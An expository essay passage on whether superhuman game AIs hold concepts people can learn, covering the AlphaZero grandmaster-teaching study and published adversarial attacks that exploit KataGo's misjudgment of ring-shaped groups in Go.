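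For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's representation of a position in the preferred line and z⁻ its representation of the corresponding position in a rejected line. They favoured directions that used few of the numbers. When AlphaZero's plan seemed to be to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

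Many of these directions represented known ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, tested it on the rest, and compared its progress with that of a network trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

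To filter for novelty, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's representations of AlphaZero's games than from those of the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters. But passing the novelty filter doesn't prove that people lacked the concept, because grandmasters might know an idea but rarely reach positions where it matters.

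Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champions Vladimir Kramnik and Hou Yifan. Each tried to find the best moves in puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
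| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with that mix of rises and falls, the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3, so the gain is less certain than their figure suggests.

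It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Studying the solutions may have primed them to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment had no control group, which could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The researchers call their result a proof of concept.

In a puzzle that illustrates one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, let Black attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the cover around Black's king, although it seems to waste a move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then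 two of four new ones after studying the solutions.

Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen, so this AlphaZero concept may be a new combination of old ones. Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new idea in words will always make it sound like familiar ones. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity.

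Before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, the teachability filter removed concepts that the student network couldn't learn, so we can't tell from the results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The 97.6% isn't the share that people couldn't learn either, because the filter also removed concepts that the student already knew. And the student was a version of AlphaZero, so it may have learned concepts that people can't, or failed to learn concepts that they can.

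### A blind spot in Go

In Go, programs that beat every human have misjudged positions that people find easy. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its moves. Its training took less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, which the researchers blocked with a simple rule. They then trained a second attacker, which lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it because KataGo fails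 to save it in time.

KataGo still lost most games to the attacker when it examined more positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. The attacker won 95.7% of games at that setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Yet the attacker is bad at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it to win without a computer's help.

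KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers retrained an earlier attacker, which then won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version. The developer added positions from the new attacks, but another retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new attacks used rings of different sizes with different shapes inside them. The researchers note that these shapes hardly affect the best way to play and that people can easily handle all of them.

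KataGo may lack a general concept of a living group and rely instead on many separate patterns that work for ordinary shapes, as the network that predicted orbits seemed to do. Or it may have a general concept that wrongly counts some doomed rings as alive. For example, if it adds up signs of safety by passing information from stone to stone, it might count the same signs twice when the stones form a loop. Researchers can't tell from the games alone which explanation is right. They would have to find the numbers inside KataGo that encode whether a group is alive and check how those numbers change when a chain of stones closes into a ring.

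Either way, the weakness could persist through so much training because few ordinary games depend on a large ring, just as few ordinary photographs contain the changes that fool image classifiers. Training on one kind of ring mostly corrects mistakes about similar rings, but a person who understands capture can apply the idea to a ring of any shape.

If KataGo has a concept of a living group, it only partly matches the human one. The rules determine whether the opponent can capture a group, and people judge this more accurately than KataGo does for these rings. So a program can be far stronger than people overall and still have a worse version of one of their concepts. People may have similar blind spots that nobody has found, because no attacker can play millions of games against a person who never learns from them.

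### Could some concepts resist teaching?

Researchers looking for concepts that can't be put in human terms could start with those that Schut and colleagues filtered out. They could also study the later layers of AlphaZero, where McGrath and colleagues found recurring patterns that mostly remain unexplained. After ruling out patterns that AlphaZero doesn't use, they could teach the remaining concepts to strong players for months and let the players see how AlphaZero would respond to moves they choose. In Schut and colleagues' study, the grandmasters had only limited time to study fixed solutions to four puzzles per concept.

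If the players still couldn't predict AlphaZero's moves, the obstacle might be calculation rather than the concept. A grandmaster may understand why a sacrifice could work but be unable to check enough continuations to know whether it works in a particular position. Researchers could test this by giving the players a program to check continuations. If their predictions then improved, they had probably understood the concept and only been unable to calculate far enough. If their predictions remained poor for one concept but not for others that required as much calculation, that would be much better evidence that people can't learn that concept.
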